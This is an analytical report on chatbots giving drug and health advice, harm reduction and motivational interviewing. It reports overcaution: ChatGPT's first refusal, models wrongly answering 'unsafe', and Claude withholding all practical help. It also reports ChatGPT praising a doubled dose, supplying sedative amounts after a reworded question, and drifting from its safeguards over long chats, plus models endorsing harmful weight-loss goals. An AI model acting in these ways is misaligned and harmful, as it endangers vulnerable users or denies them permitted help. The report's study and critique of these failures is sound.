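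So a large increase in drug use looks unlikely, but the objection isn't refuted for every service. Even if a service did increase use, total harm could still fall. If it lowers the danger of each occasion of use by a fraction *r*, the number of occasions has to grow by *r/(1 − r)* before total harm returns to its original level. For a service that cuts the danger by a third, that would take a 50 per cent increase in use.

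Most clients of a needle exchange were injecting long before their first visit, but a chatbot also gets questions from curious people who haven't yet decided to take anything. Its advice also reduces total harm only if it makes each use safer. Advice on getting a stronger effect can increase both how often people use a drug and how dangerous each use is.

### Sam Nelson's conversations with ChatGPT

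Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student from California, died of an overdose on 31 May 2025. The fullest account of his ChatGPT use is SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), based on 18 months of chat logs that his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave the news site.

In November 2023, Nelson, then 18, asked ChatGPT how much of a widely sold herbal drug would give him a strong high. He said he wanted to avoid an overdose and couldn't find much information online. ChatGPT refused within four seconds and told him to see a health professional. Nelson replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

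Nelson came back to the subject of drugs many times, between homework, computer problems and arguments with friends. In February 2025, he asked whether it was safe to combine a high dose of a sedative with another drug, and ChatGPT told him it wasn't. He changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", and after a short exchange it gave him specific instructions, including a limit on the amount. On other occasions he presented his questions as theoretical, or ordered ChatGPT not to dodge them.

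By then, ChatGPT was sometimes encouraging Nelson. It drew up a plan for misusing an over-the-counter medicine based on how intoxicated he wanted to be, and suggested music to accompany it. Hours later, when he said he might take twice as much next time, it praised his "good harm reduction instincts".

Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to report that Nelson had taken an enormous overdose of the sedative the night before. ChatGPT called this a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. The conversation went on for about ten hours, and ChatGPT's answers became milder. Nelson asked whether the drugs he was taking could blur his vision, and said he didn't want to hear about the dangers because he didn't want to worry. ChatGPT mentioned that his nervous system might be slowing down, but called the symptom normal and probably temporary. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist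 at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers, and would have told Nelson that his worry was justified.

Nelson survived that day. He told his mother about his drug and alcohol use, and on 30 May they went to a clinic, which gave him a number to call for a psychiatric appointment. Shortly after midnight, he told ChatGPT how much of the herbal drug he had taken and asked whether a small amount of the sedative would ease his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and said he should take the sedative only if he had not drunk alcohol or taken similar drugs. It then suggested an amount to take if he felt bad enough and offered more help, possibly with a third drug, if he was still sick an hour later.

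His mother found him early that afternoon. The toxicology report attributed his death to alcohol, the sedative and the herbal drug. The combination had probably slowed his nervous system until he stopped breathing. He had been drinking, which ChatGPT's condition ruled out. SFGATE reports that he may have taken a much stronger relative of the herbal drug, one he had asked about at the start of that conversation.

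### The lawsuit

Turner-Scott told SFGATE in January 2026 that she did not have the energy to sue, but on 12 May she and Nelson's stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and claim that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. They want damages and an order to pause OpenAI's healthcare products, including ChatGPT Health, which lets people link their medical records to the chatbot.

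The complaint blames the change in ChatGPT's answers on GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* reports that OpenAI is also alleged to have knowingly weakened its safeguards in newer versions. The answers in the logs do become more permissive, but the logs can't establish what anyone at the company knew.

Some of the plaintiffs' public statements go beyond what the published logs show. Readers can compare SFGATE's findings with *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs.

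| Issue | What the plaintiffs' side says | What SFGATE reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who brought up the sedative | ChatGPT's dosage recommendation was unprompted | Nelson asked whether the sedative would help; ChatGPT supplied the amount |
| Warning | ChatGPT gave not even a basic warning that the mix could be fatal | ChatGPT called the combination dangerous and warned against adding the sedative to alcohol |
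| Following the advice | Nelson died after following ChatGPT's medical advice | He had been drinking, contrary to the advice |

On a narrow reading, the first two claims may still be right. Nelson asked whether to take the sedative, not how much, and "dangerous" is a weaker warning than "this could kill you". The last row matters most for causation. Nobody has established whether Nelson would have taken the sedative without ChatGPT's answer, or whether he would have survived if he had not been drinking.

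OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes the company's response that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. OpenAI also said that current safeguards are meant to identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and guide people to real-world help. The company retired GPT-4o in February 2026, three months before the suit.

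Tech Justice Law lists the case, *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI Foundation*, as active, and no judgment on its allegations has been reported. California's Judicial Council has coordinated a group of similar cases about GPT-4o in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side in August. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that many of Tech Justice Law's suits have joined the coordinated proceeding, but it is unclear whether Nelson's is among them. The families in the wider litigation were still pursuing their claims at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

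Plaintiffs have also made the claim about unlicensed medicine outside recreational drug cases. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive.

### What the conversations lacked

ChatGPT had several of the features that make harm reduction services attractive. It was free and available at midnight, and after the early refusals it did not lecture. Its advice took Nelson's drug use as a given and often came with limits and conditions.

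But harm reduction workers don't usually do what ChatGPT did. In Virdi's *ChatGPT’s Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen’s Overdose*, the educator Phoenix Mohawk Kellye calls it a misconception that harm reduction workers can safely tell people what dose to take. Joshua White, who founded a support line for people using psychedelics, says that validation can be part of harm reduction but is sometimes dangerous, and that a person can usually tell when it is. ChatGPT validated a plan to double a dose in much the same tone a worker might use to praise someone for carrying naloxone.

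ChatGPT also pursued the wrong goal when it helped Nelson get a stronger effect, which added to the danger however carefully it worded its advice. A needle exchange aims to reduce the risk of infection from an injection that would happen anyway. Nelson's decision to take something doesn't excuse ChatGPT's help, because he had not yet decided how much to take.

The last conversation shows how much a service depends on observation. Staff at a supervised site would have seen that Nelson was drunk. ChatGPT gave advice that applied only if he had not drunk alcohol, which left him to apply the condition himself while intoxicated and sick. It could have asked whether he had been drinking. An honest answer would have ruled out the advice, and if Nelson had lied or ignored the question, that would have been a reason to assume he had been drinking. Smolin told SFGATE that the case shows how AI fails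 to ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires.

Some failures may have occurred because Nelson had used ChatGPT for so long. OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training can degrade in long conversations. ChatGPT could also draw on earlier chats, and its store of them was full by the time Nelson died. He had given the system a long record of escalating drug use, including an overdose two weeks before his death, but its answers seem to have adapted more to his tone than to his risk.

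The case contains both errors described at the start of this report. The first refusal was over-restriction. Nelson had said that he wanted to avoid an overdose, and ChatGPT could have told him what makes the drug more dangerous, which symptoms need an ambulance and why he shouldn't take it alone, without helping him get a strong high. Instead, he learned that asking plainly brought no help. The answer on the last night was under-intervention. To intervene sufficiently, ChatGPT needed to refuse to suggest any amount, explain that nausea could be a sign of poisoning, ask about alcohol, and tell him to call poison control or wake his mother, who already knew about his drug use.

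Neither of those better answers is a simple yes or no. OpenAI has since adopted safe completion, which trains models to give the most helpful answer they can within safety limits, rather than just to decide whether to refuse.

### Duties borrowed from pharmacists

American courts have already ruled on what pharmacists owe the people who rely on them for drugs and drug information. For a long time, many courts treated pharmacists as little more than warehouse clerks who filled whatever a doctor ordered. A Pennsylvania court rejected that view in *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), after a pharmacy supplied a headache medicine without warning about the maximum amount and the patient took far too much. Later cases added more specific duties, which some lawyers think can also apply to chatbots. These duties fit well with harm reduction, although none of the courts mentioned it.

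A pharmacist who already has information showing that a drug could harm a customer should warn them. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a pharmacist overrode a computer alert based on the pharmacy's record of a customer's allergy. The Illinois Supreme Court held that she had a duty to tell the customer or the doctor, partly because a telephone call takes so little effort. Nelson had told ChatGPT what he had taken, so the system didn't have to investigate him to determine that he needed a warning. Giving one would have taken even less effort than a telephone call.

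She should also refuse what is clearly dangerous while continuing to serve the person in other ways. Declining to suggest an amount of the sedative, without ending the conversation, would have met this duty. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer is using it unreasonably fast. That ruling also supports a duty to notice escalating patterns, since one early refill may mean nothing but a pharmacist can't claim to be unaware of the problem by the fifth.

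The pharmacist's remaining duty is to give complete information once she has started giving any. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), a pharmacy gave a customer a short list of side effects that left out a serious one. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the pharmacy's liability because a customer could take such a list to be complete. ChatGPT's warning to Nelson may have had a similar effect. It called the combination dangerous and then gave an amount, which implied that the amount took the danger into account.

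The argument is a good explanation of what went wrong on the last night, but it is less helpful with the early conversations. Unlike a pharmacist, who knows the customer's name and usually the doctor's, a chatbot may not know who is typing. The label on a pharmacy bottle is also accurate, while nobody knows exactly what is in an illegal pill. Courts in different states disagree about how much pharmacists have to warn people, so there is no single American rule to copy.

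A system can detect that someone's drug use is escalating only if it stores what he said earlier, but many people ask a chatbot about drugs because they don't want a record. The pharmacy cases suggest a compromise in which the duty covers only information the system already has. If a service keeps a user's past chats to personalise its answers, it should also use them to recognise danger. If he turns memory off, it has to rely on the current conversation.

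Supporters of this approach also argue that refusals drive people to worse sources, such as forums and friends. This is plausible, and Nelson's first conversation fits it. But no published study seems to have followed people after a chatbot refused them and compared their outcomes with those of people who got a careful answer. Until one does, the case against blanket refusal rests on evidence from clinics and needle exchanges, whose staff can see the people they are helping.

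### What standard should apply?

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, by Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon, bases its proposal for chatbots on the rules for American doctors. A doctor who prescribes a banned drug can go to prison, but no federal law stops her from counselling a patient who uses one, and professional guidelines recommend such counselling. Etkin and Joralemon want chatbots likewise to refuse to help anyone obtain or make illegal drugs, but not to withhold information that could save a life.

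Malpractice law does not currently cover chatbots because they have no professional licence, and the legal protections for needle exchange workers do not cover them either. California's chatbot law addresses suicide risk in companion chatbots but not drug advice. However, a federal court in Florida has let a product liability claim over a chatbot proceed, so judges may consider whether a company supplied unsafe guidance that it could expect people to rely on.

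Under the Petrie-Flom Center proposal, chatbots would be allowed, and perhaps expected, to answer questions about drug interactions and overdose risks. Their answers would include referrals to addiction specialists and harm reduction services. Companies would look for problems in aggregate data and voluntary reports instead of tracking individual users, which could scare people away. Developers would train models to distinguish questions about safety, which the models should answer, from requests for help obtaining or making drugs.

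The last part is the hardest to apply. Its examples are easy because testing a drug for fentanyl is clearly about safety and manufacturing methamphetamine isn't. Nelson's first message, however, was about both safety and a stronger effect, in the same sentence. A system that sorted messages by motive would have to treat it as only one or the other. It would do better to sort the information it might give in reply, so that it could explain the danger signs and leave out how to get a strong high. Users would then also gain much less by rewording a question, as Nelson had learned to do.

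Under the pharmacist argument, a system should notice when one person's use is escalating, but Etkin and Joralemon warn against tracking individuals. The two positions are compatible if the system responds to the pattern within the user's own conversations and the company doesn't build a file on him. However, a company worried about lawsuits has reasons to keep all its records of users' conversations.

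### Doubts from drug users, and chatbots built for them

Organisations of people who use drugs have argued for decades for accurate information without judgment, but Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs is wary of chatbots. She told Filter, in *Harm Reduction Without Humans*, that AI pools information from many sources and can reach conclusions too general for a particular person, and that it cannot feel responsible for the consequences. She wants humans to supervise such systems and people who use drugs to take part from planning to evaluation.

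In TalkingDrugs' *Is There a Place for AI in Harm Reduction?*, the editor of Bluelight, a long-running drug forum, makes the more practical objection that AI lacks first-hand experience of drug markets, including the signs of an adulterated product. This knowledge is local and goes out of date within weeks, so a chatbot that is entirely right about a pure drug can still be badly wrong about the pill someone has.

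A sympathetic manner can make such errors harder to spot. Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health co-wrote a 2024 study in which clinicians assessed AI answers to real questions from online recovery forums. The clinicians often rated the answers as warm and high-quality, but some answers recommended detoxing at home in cases that needed medical supervision, gave incorrect helplines or failed to respond properly to suicidal thoughts. Curtis told Filter that systems should not give detox guidance or recommend medication on their own, and should have reliable ways to involve people when the risk is acute.

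Several charities have built narrower chatbots. Drugbot, from the British charity Cranstoun and the company Substancy, sorts each question by type and answers from a fixed set of sources. It avoids questions about buying or making drugs and directs people to human help when it detects signs of overdose, wounds or a first injection. Its developers opened it to professionals first, and Cranstoun says testing covered more than 20,000 messages. In May 2025, Australia's Alcohol and Drug Foundation released dib, which draws only on the foundation's website.

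Argentina's harm reduction association runs a WhatsApp chatbot called Toxibot, which around 30,000 people used in its first year. Drug checking groups send it photographs and test results for pills, and anyone can look these up. This gives Toxibot some of the local knowledge that Bluelight's editor thinks AI lacks. It also passes some questions to a version of ChatGPT that the association describes as experimental and outside its control.

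Restricting a system's sources doesn't settle every question about what it should say. Drugbot's sources include Wikipedia and a user-written website. Filter reports that Drugbot doesn't independently give medical detox guidance, but when the writer for TalkingDrugs asked about tapering off heroin, it gave some initial advice and recommended seeking support. These tools have clearer limits than ChatGPT did with Nelson, but neither article reports evidence on whether their users come to less harm.

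### HRIPBench

*HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of what models know about safer drug use. It has 2,160 questions, with answers and supporting evidence from four harm reduction sources. Of these, 1,638 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking a certain drug. Another 372 ask for a quantity such as a dose or a duration, and 150 ask how risky it is to mix two substances. Eleven models answered each question twice, once without help and once with relevant passages from the sources provided.

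Answering from memory, none of the models reached 90 per cent on the yes-or-no questions. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 88.8 per cent, and a medical model called OpenBio-70B scored 59 per cent because it answered no to almost everything. Given the passages, nearly all improved, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 95.3 per cent. Larger models weren't always better, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did worse from memory than the 14-billion one.

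The errors on these questions leaned towards caution. When GPT-4.1 answered yes from memory, it was right 96 per cent of the time, but it answered no to 22 per cent of the questions whose correct answer was yes. Someone who finds that a chatbot calls everything unsafe may stop believing its accurate warnings.

The models were least accurate on quantities, often scoring below 60 per cent even when Wang and colleagues allowed for some deviation from the source. They tended to overestimate the risk of mixing substances but sometimes dangerously underestimated it. One model rated a combination as low risk under medical supervision, although the source lists it as dangerous because the person may pass out and choke. The passages eliminated these severe underestimates but made milder ones more common.

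These results support the narrower steps on the ladder. A model that is fairly good at assessing whether something is dangerous but poor at assessing how much to take should give more advice about danger than about dosage. Harm reduction workers describe their own practice in a similar way.

The eleven models are now old, so their scores are a baseline for 2025, not an estimate for current systems. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, also extracted most of the benchmark's questions and answers from the sources. The benchmark counts a refusal as a failure to respond, which suits its purpose but gives no credit for refusing a question that should be refused. It also presents each question on its own, so Nelson's question about nausea would appear without the overdose two weeks earlier, the drinking, or the request not to be worried.

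## Motivational interviewing and its use by chatbots

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. The American psychologist William Miller described it in 1983 after working with problem drinkers, and later developed it with fellow psychologist Stephen Rollnick. While harm reduction is mostly about what to tell someone who may take a risk, motivational interviewing is about how to talk with someone who is still deciding and may stop listening once the warnings start. It sits low on an intervention ladder because it leaves every option open. However, the counsellor usually hopes for a particular outcome, which critics see as hidden pressure.

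### How the method works

Miller and Rollnick define motivational interviewing as "a particular way of talking to people about change and growth" (quoted in *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*). They start from ambivalence, which means wanting two things that conflict. A smoker, for example, wants to stop coughing and also wants the cigarette after dinner. Her statements in favour of change, such as "I hate waking up like this", are called change talk, and her statements in favour of carrying on, such as "it's the only break I get", are called sustain talk.

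If a counsellor argues for quitting, an ambivalent smoker tends to argue back, and so spends the session listening to herself defend smoking. Miller and Rollnick call the urge to correct people the righting reflex, and counsellors spend much of their training learning to resist it. The counsellor instead tries to get the smoker to argue for quitting, mainly by using four skills.

- Open questions can't be answered with yes or no, such as "What would be different if you stopped?"
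- Affirmations recognise something real that the person has done, such as getting through a week without smoking.
- Reflections restate what she said. A simple one changes the words, and a complex one adds a guess at the meaning or connects it to something she said earlier.
- Summaries collect her main points, usually with her reasons for change near the end.

*Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) describes four processes in a motivational interviewing conversation. The counsellor first builds rapport (engaging) and agrees on a topic (focusing), then draws out the person's reasons for change (evoking). They discuss concrete steps (planning) only once the person seems motivated enough. Before giving information, the counsellor asks permission, then keeps the information brief and asks what the person makes of it.

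When a client objects, the counsellor doesn't push harder. Miller and Rollnick used to call this "rolling with resistance", but they dropped the phrase in the third edition of their textbook because "resistance" made the client sound like the problem. They now distinguish sustain talk, a normal part of ambivalence, from discord, which is friction between client and counsellor that the counsellor often causes.

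### A man who wants to stop his antidepressant

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has taken an antidepressant for a year, feels flat all the time and is going to stop this weekend.

A lecturing chatbot might reply, "You should never stop an antidepressant suddenly. You could get withdrawal symptoms and your depression could return. Please speak to your doctor first." This is good medical advice, but in his next two replies the man gives three reasons to stop and none to wait. He first says that his doctor only ever tells him to give it time. When the chatbot repeats that stopping suddenly is dangerous, he says he has read about plenty of people who stopped without any trouble, and that it's his body.

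With a man who wants to stop his medicine abruptly, a chatbot using motivational interviewing might begin, "You're tired of feeling flat, and you want it to end soon." He agrees and says he felt nothing at his sister's wedding. The chatbot asks what was going on when he decided to start the medicine. He says he couldn't get out of bed and nearly lost his job, and he never wants to go back to that. The chatbot replies, "So you want your feelings back, and you don't want to end up where you were. Could I tell you what can happen when people stop all at once?"

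He agrees. The chatbot explains in two sentences that stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, bad sleep and anxiety, which people easily mistake for the old illness, and that doctors usually reduce the dose in stages. It asks what he makes of that. He says he could wait a week or two, but he isn't going back to that doctor. The chatbot asks who else he would trust to take the flatness seriously, and he thinks of the pharmacist.

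He gets the same facts in both versions, but in the second he also explains why he started the medicine and suggests waiting himself. The chatbot's goal was only to keep him from stopping abruptly, not to influence whether he would be taking an antidepressant next year. That goal determines what counts as change talk. If the goal had been to keep him on the medicine, "I want my feelings back" would have been sustain talk, and the chatbot would have tried to steer him away from what bothers him most.

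### Reactance

The lecture goes badly partly because of reactance, the tendency to defend a freedom that feels threatened. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. When people feel someone trying to take away a freedom they believe they have, they may exercise it at once, want it more than before, or turn against whoever objected. In an early experiment, students rated some music records, learned that one of them would not be available, and then rated that record higher the second time. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen (2005) found that reactance to health messages consists of anger and counter-arguments mixed together, which is roughly how the man responded.

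In 1993, Miller and two colleagues looked for a similar effect by giving 42 problem drinkers feedback on their drinking in either a confrontational or a sympathetic style. Confrontation produced more arguing and interrupting, and the more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later. However, the two styles did not differ significantly in their overall effect on drinking, and the clients with the worst problems may have provoked the most confrontation.

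Reactance is therefore a good reason to word a warning carefully and not repeat it, but not a reason to omit it.

### Evidence from trials with human counsellors

Reviews usually report the effect of motivational interviewing as a standardised mean difference, *d = (M₁ − M₀)/SD*, which is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the spread of individual results. Rosemarie Schwenker and colleagues reviewed 93 studies with 22,776 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. They compared motivational interviewing for alcohol and drug use with no treatment and found a *d* of 0.48 just after the sessions. If results follow a bell curve, a random person from the counselled group would do better than a random person from the other group about 63 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

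That estimate comes from only six studies with 471 people, and its plausible range is 0.07 (almost no effect) to 0.89. Schwenker's team rated the estimate's certainty as low and judged 69 of the 93 studies at high risk of bias. According to Cochrane's *Review Update*, the benefit over no treatment lasts only a short time.

The measured benefit of motivational interviewing depends on what it is compared with. Brad Lundahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 119 studies and found an average effect size of 0.28 against weak comparisons such as waiting lists. Against other specific treatments it was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. A chatbot that would otherwise give no counselling is closer to the first case, so the method may be worth using even if it works no better than other treatments.

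The effects also fade for other behaviours. *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes* found gains for up to a year, though they tended to shrink over time, and no good evidence of gains beyond that. Frost, Campbell and colleagues (2018) reviewed earlier reviews in *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change*. They found mostly low-quality evidence, and the better-supported benefits mainly lasted less than six months.

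*The effects of motivational interviewing on patients with comorbid substance use* reports an unusual delayed benefit. The study included 135 patients admitted to a psychiatric emergency unit, half of whom received two sessions of motivational interviewing on top of usual treatment. The groups hardly differed for a year. At two years, the motivational interviewing group was using substances on 7.3 fewer days a month than the other group, after accounting for where each group began. Two sessions could in principle have a delayed effect, but this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The patients reported their own use and knew which treatment they had received, and only one of the four follow-ups showed a clear difference.

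It is also uncertain why the method works when it does. People who express a larger share of change talk tend to reduce risky behaviour more. But someone who is already about to quit has more to say in favour of quitting, so the talk could be a sign of change rather than its cause.

### Trials with suicidal people

Trials of motivational interviewing for suicidal people have so far been disappointing, though the method looks promising because suicidal people are often ambivalent too, wanting both to live and to die.

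*Motivational Interviewing to Address Suicidal Ideation* (2020) compared usual care for veterans in psychiatric hospital with usual care plus two sessions of motivational interviewing and a telephone call. Suicidal thoughts decreased in every group over six months, with no significant differences between groups. The trial could have missed a real benefit, since the results tended to favour motivational interviewing, usual hospital care is already intensive, and only 132 people took part. One version of the treatment explored the patient's ambivalence before trying to resolve it, while the other tried to resolve it from the start by strengthening the motivation to live. Exploratory analyses favoured the second version, which is a reason to be wary of a chatbot that invites a suicidal person to elaborate on reasons for both living and dying. A trial of the second version with 470 veterans has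 finished recruiting, according to Tundra Space's *Motivational Interviewing to Address Suicidal Ideation for Veterans at High Risk*.

Grupp-Phelan, Stevens and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of a Motivational Interviewing–Based Intervention on Initiation of Mental Health Treatment*, had the more modest goal of getting suicidal adolescents into treatment. They enrolled 159 who had visited an emergency department for something else. By two months, 51 per cent of those who got the intervention had started treatment, by their parents' account, compared with 35 per cent of the others. The difference was not quite statistically significant. By six months the figures were 73 and 52 per cent, a significant difference, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Suicidal thoughts and depression did not improve more in either group. The intervention also included follow-up calls and help with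 appointments, which may matter more than the counselling style and which a chatbot can't easily provide.

The study closest to a chatbot's situation is by Janssen and colleagues at 113 Suicide Prevention, a Dutch helpline that people contact by text chat. They used questionnaires from 756 visitors to compare chats from before and after counsellors trained in motivational interviewing. Visitors' urge to die dropped by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, with a difference of 0.03 points between them. Visitors who liked their chat may have been more likely to fill in the second questionnaire, so the study may overstate the drop.

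The counsellors used the right techniques 93 per cent of the time. But less than half of what visitors said about change was change talk, against a benchmark of 78 per cent. Counsellors also asked roughly two questions for every reflection. Janssen's team suspects that chats of under an hour left too little time to evoke change talk, because people in crisis first need to describe how bad things are, which is mostly sustain talk. The benchmark came from other kinds of treatment, so it may also be unrealistic for someone in an emergency.

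### Language models as counsellors

MIBot, a chatbot from the University of Toronto and the city's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, tries to move ambivalent smokers towards deciding to quit. An earlier version asked scripted questions and used a language model only for the reflections. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a later version, which is GPT-4o with a long prompt that clinicians helped to write. The researchers had to stop it from talking too much, assuming how much people smoked and rushing into plans. A second copy of the model checked every reply before the smoker saw it.

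The 106 participants, all smokers and nearly all with little confidence that they could quit, talked with MIBot for about 19 minutes. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 2.8 before the conversation, 4.6 just after it and 4.5 a week later. Around 60 per cent gained confidence and 14 per cent lost some. The importance they placed on quitting rose by half a point, but their readiness to quit right away did not change significantly.

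Confidence predicts quitting, but the study had no control group. The team chose participants with low confidence scores, and people chosen for a low score on any imprecise measure tend to score higher the next time, even without help. The participants were also paid and may have wanted to give the researchers a good result. For comparison, Ali and colleagues mention a study in which five sessions with human counsellors raised confidence by 2.5 points.

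Ninety-eight per cent of MIBot's statements were consistent with motivational interviewing, against 92 per cent in a collection of high-quality human sessions. It made 1.3 reflections per question, within the recommended range of one to two. Change talk made up 59 per cent of what smokers said for or against quitting, compared with 53 per cent in the human sessions. A program built on GPT-4o did this scoring, though its labels agreed reasonably well with those of human raters. The smokers gave MIBot 42 out of 50 for empathy, while nurses in another study averaged 46. MIBot did poorly at showing interest in the smokers as whole people and at helping them make a plan.

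The missing control group looks more serious in light of *Bloom* (2025), which compared a physical activity app with and without a language-model coach. On a scale that multiplies minutes of activity by effort, reported activity rose by 334 units with the coach and 346 units without it. Results varied so much between people that the study could have missed a moderate benefit. But if the researchers had tested only the version with the coach, the coach would have looked very effective.

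Selina Meyer and David Elsweiler tested the method itself in a controlled trial. In *You tell me* (2024), they report that 164 German speakers chatted about eating better, procrastinating less or living more sustainably. Half the chats used ordinary GPT-4 for the middle of the conversation, and in the other half the software specified which counselling technique GPT-4 should use in each reply. In *LLM-based conversational agents for behaviour change support* (2025), they conclude that short chats made people readier to change and that the counselling principles reduced potential harms. The method's clearest contribution may therefore have been safety rather than extra motivation.

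Some participants disliked the chatbot's approach. When it asked one person what their next step would be, they replied, "You tell me," even though it had told participants at the start not to expect advice.

Other work has mostly measured technique. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models matched trained therapists on real clinical transcripts and sometimes did better. Matching trained therapists is a lower standard than it sounds, since many don't reach even beginner level after training. Transcripts also can't show how a client would have reacted to the model's words. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) reports that a chatbot for people ambivalent about their diet used the techniques about as well as human counsellors. But good technique can make no difference to the outcome, as happened at the Dutch helpline.

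Models may also lose the motivational interviewing style as a conversation goes on. The Australian trade magazine mivision reports that in a Flinders University test with simulated patients, ChatGPT-4 eventually drifted into long stretches of "telling" and inappropriate responses. Most of these systems are prompted to use the method, whereas PsychoSafe trains a model's refusals partly on it.

In their review *New Doc on the Block*, Karve, Calpey and colleagues (2025) found 15 studies of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing, of which only three were randomised. A planned trial at the University of California, San Francisco, would add a good deal to this evidence, with a target of 440 smokers according to its public record, *Technology-based motivational interviewing to help adults quit smoking*. No trial has yet shown that a language model using the method prevents serious harm.

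### Adaptive capitulation

A chatbot can sound supportive and discouraging while still helping with what it discourages. *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) describes this failure in three commercial models. In the test script, a user says she felt like she was dying today, then says people treat her as past her prime at thirty. In her third message, she asks for something she hopes will make people respect her: a designer bag, a famous partner, or weight loss with appetite suppressants and perhaps cosmetic surgery, depending on the version.

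Lee ran each version 100 times on each model, 900 sessions in all, and scored the final reply on two questions. The table gives the average across the three versions.

| Model | Said the thing would not solve the underlying problem | Helped her get it, or endorsed it as a route to status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

GPT and Grok usually did both. One way of doing both is adaptive capitulation, in which the model agrees that the world is unfair to the user and treats that as a reason to help. Lee's clearest example is from Grok, which told the user that people look down on "excuses, not scales" and then supplied a full weight-loss programme. This differs from ordinary flattery because the model openly disagrees with the user about what will make her feel better, but a distressed user can ignore the disagreement and still use the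 instructions.

Claude avoided this by withholding all practical help, even basic information about losing weight. Lee counts that withholding as a failure too, because it assumes that the user's goal has no legitimate part. Claude also asked roughly four questions per reply, and sometimes seven. A motivational interviewer would object to this, since several questions at once feel like an interrogation.

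The proposed remedy, Minimal Reattributive Sufficiency, is to add the smallest prompt that could help the user see her problem differently, without arguing against what she wants. It draws on motivational interviewing and reactance theory. In the bag example, the chatbot could ask what she would like to carry in it, which moves her attention from status to use. The chatbot can ask this whether or not it helps her buy the bag.

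Nobody has tested whether this works. Lee calls it a design principle and leaves both testing it and detecting when to use it to future work. By the standards of an intervention ladder, it has the advantage of restricting the user little, but there is no evidence yet that it is sufficient. One question about a bag seems unlikely to do much for someone who felt like dying that morning. The weight-loss prompt is longer and includes the statement that the most beautiful body is a healthy one. That is closer to a slogan than to an open question, and it could hurt someone with an eating disorder.

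The evidence for the failure itself is also weaker than the figure of 900 sessions suggests. Lee set the models to vary their replies as little as possible, so the sessions are mostly repeats of nine combinations of model and script. The scores can't separate adaptive capitulation from replies that merely give mixed messages, so the paper doesn't establish how common adaptive capitulation is. The second score also counts almost any practical help as a failure. GPT's advice to see a doctor and a therapist was part of a reply that failed, although a good counsellor might have given the same advice.

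### Does the method manipulate people?

Motivational interviewing partly steers the conversation, and the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Motivational interviewing for substance abuse* calls it "semi-directive". A client may think the counsellor is only listening, while the counsellor is choosing which of the client's remarks to reflect back. This steering is unusually easy to see in Meyer and Elsweiler's system, which labelled each message as change talk or sustain talk. It could then instruct GPT-4 to use a reframe, described as useful for "defusing sustain talk", and the user saw only a sympathetic reply.

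Miller and Rollnick answer that the method can only strengthen motives a person already has, and that counsellors must use it for the client's benefit, not their own. The first point is weaker than it seems, because ambivalent people have motives both for and against change, and a skilled counsellor could strengthen either.

Their better reply is that counsellors should decide beforehand whether to steer at all. If no outcome is clearly better for the client, as with donating a kidney or having a child, the counsellor should stay neutral and give both sides equal attention. Miller and Gary Rose (2015) add that weighing pros and cons evenly suits neutral counselling but can weaken the commitment of someone who is still ambivalent about a change she needs to make. Because even-handedness also influences clients, a counsellor who always chooses it is still responsible for its effects.

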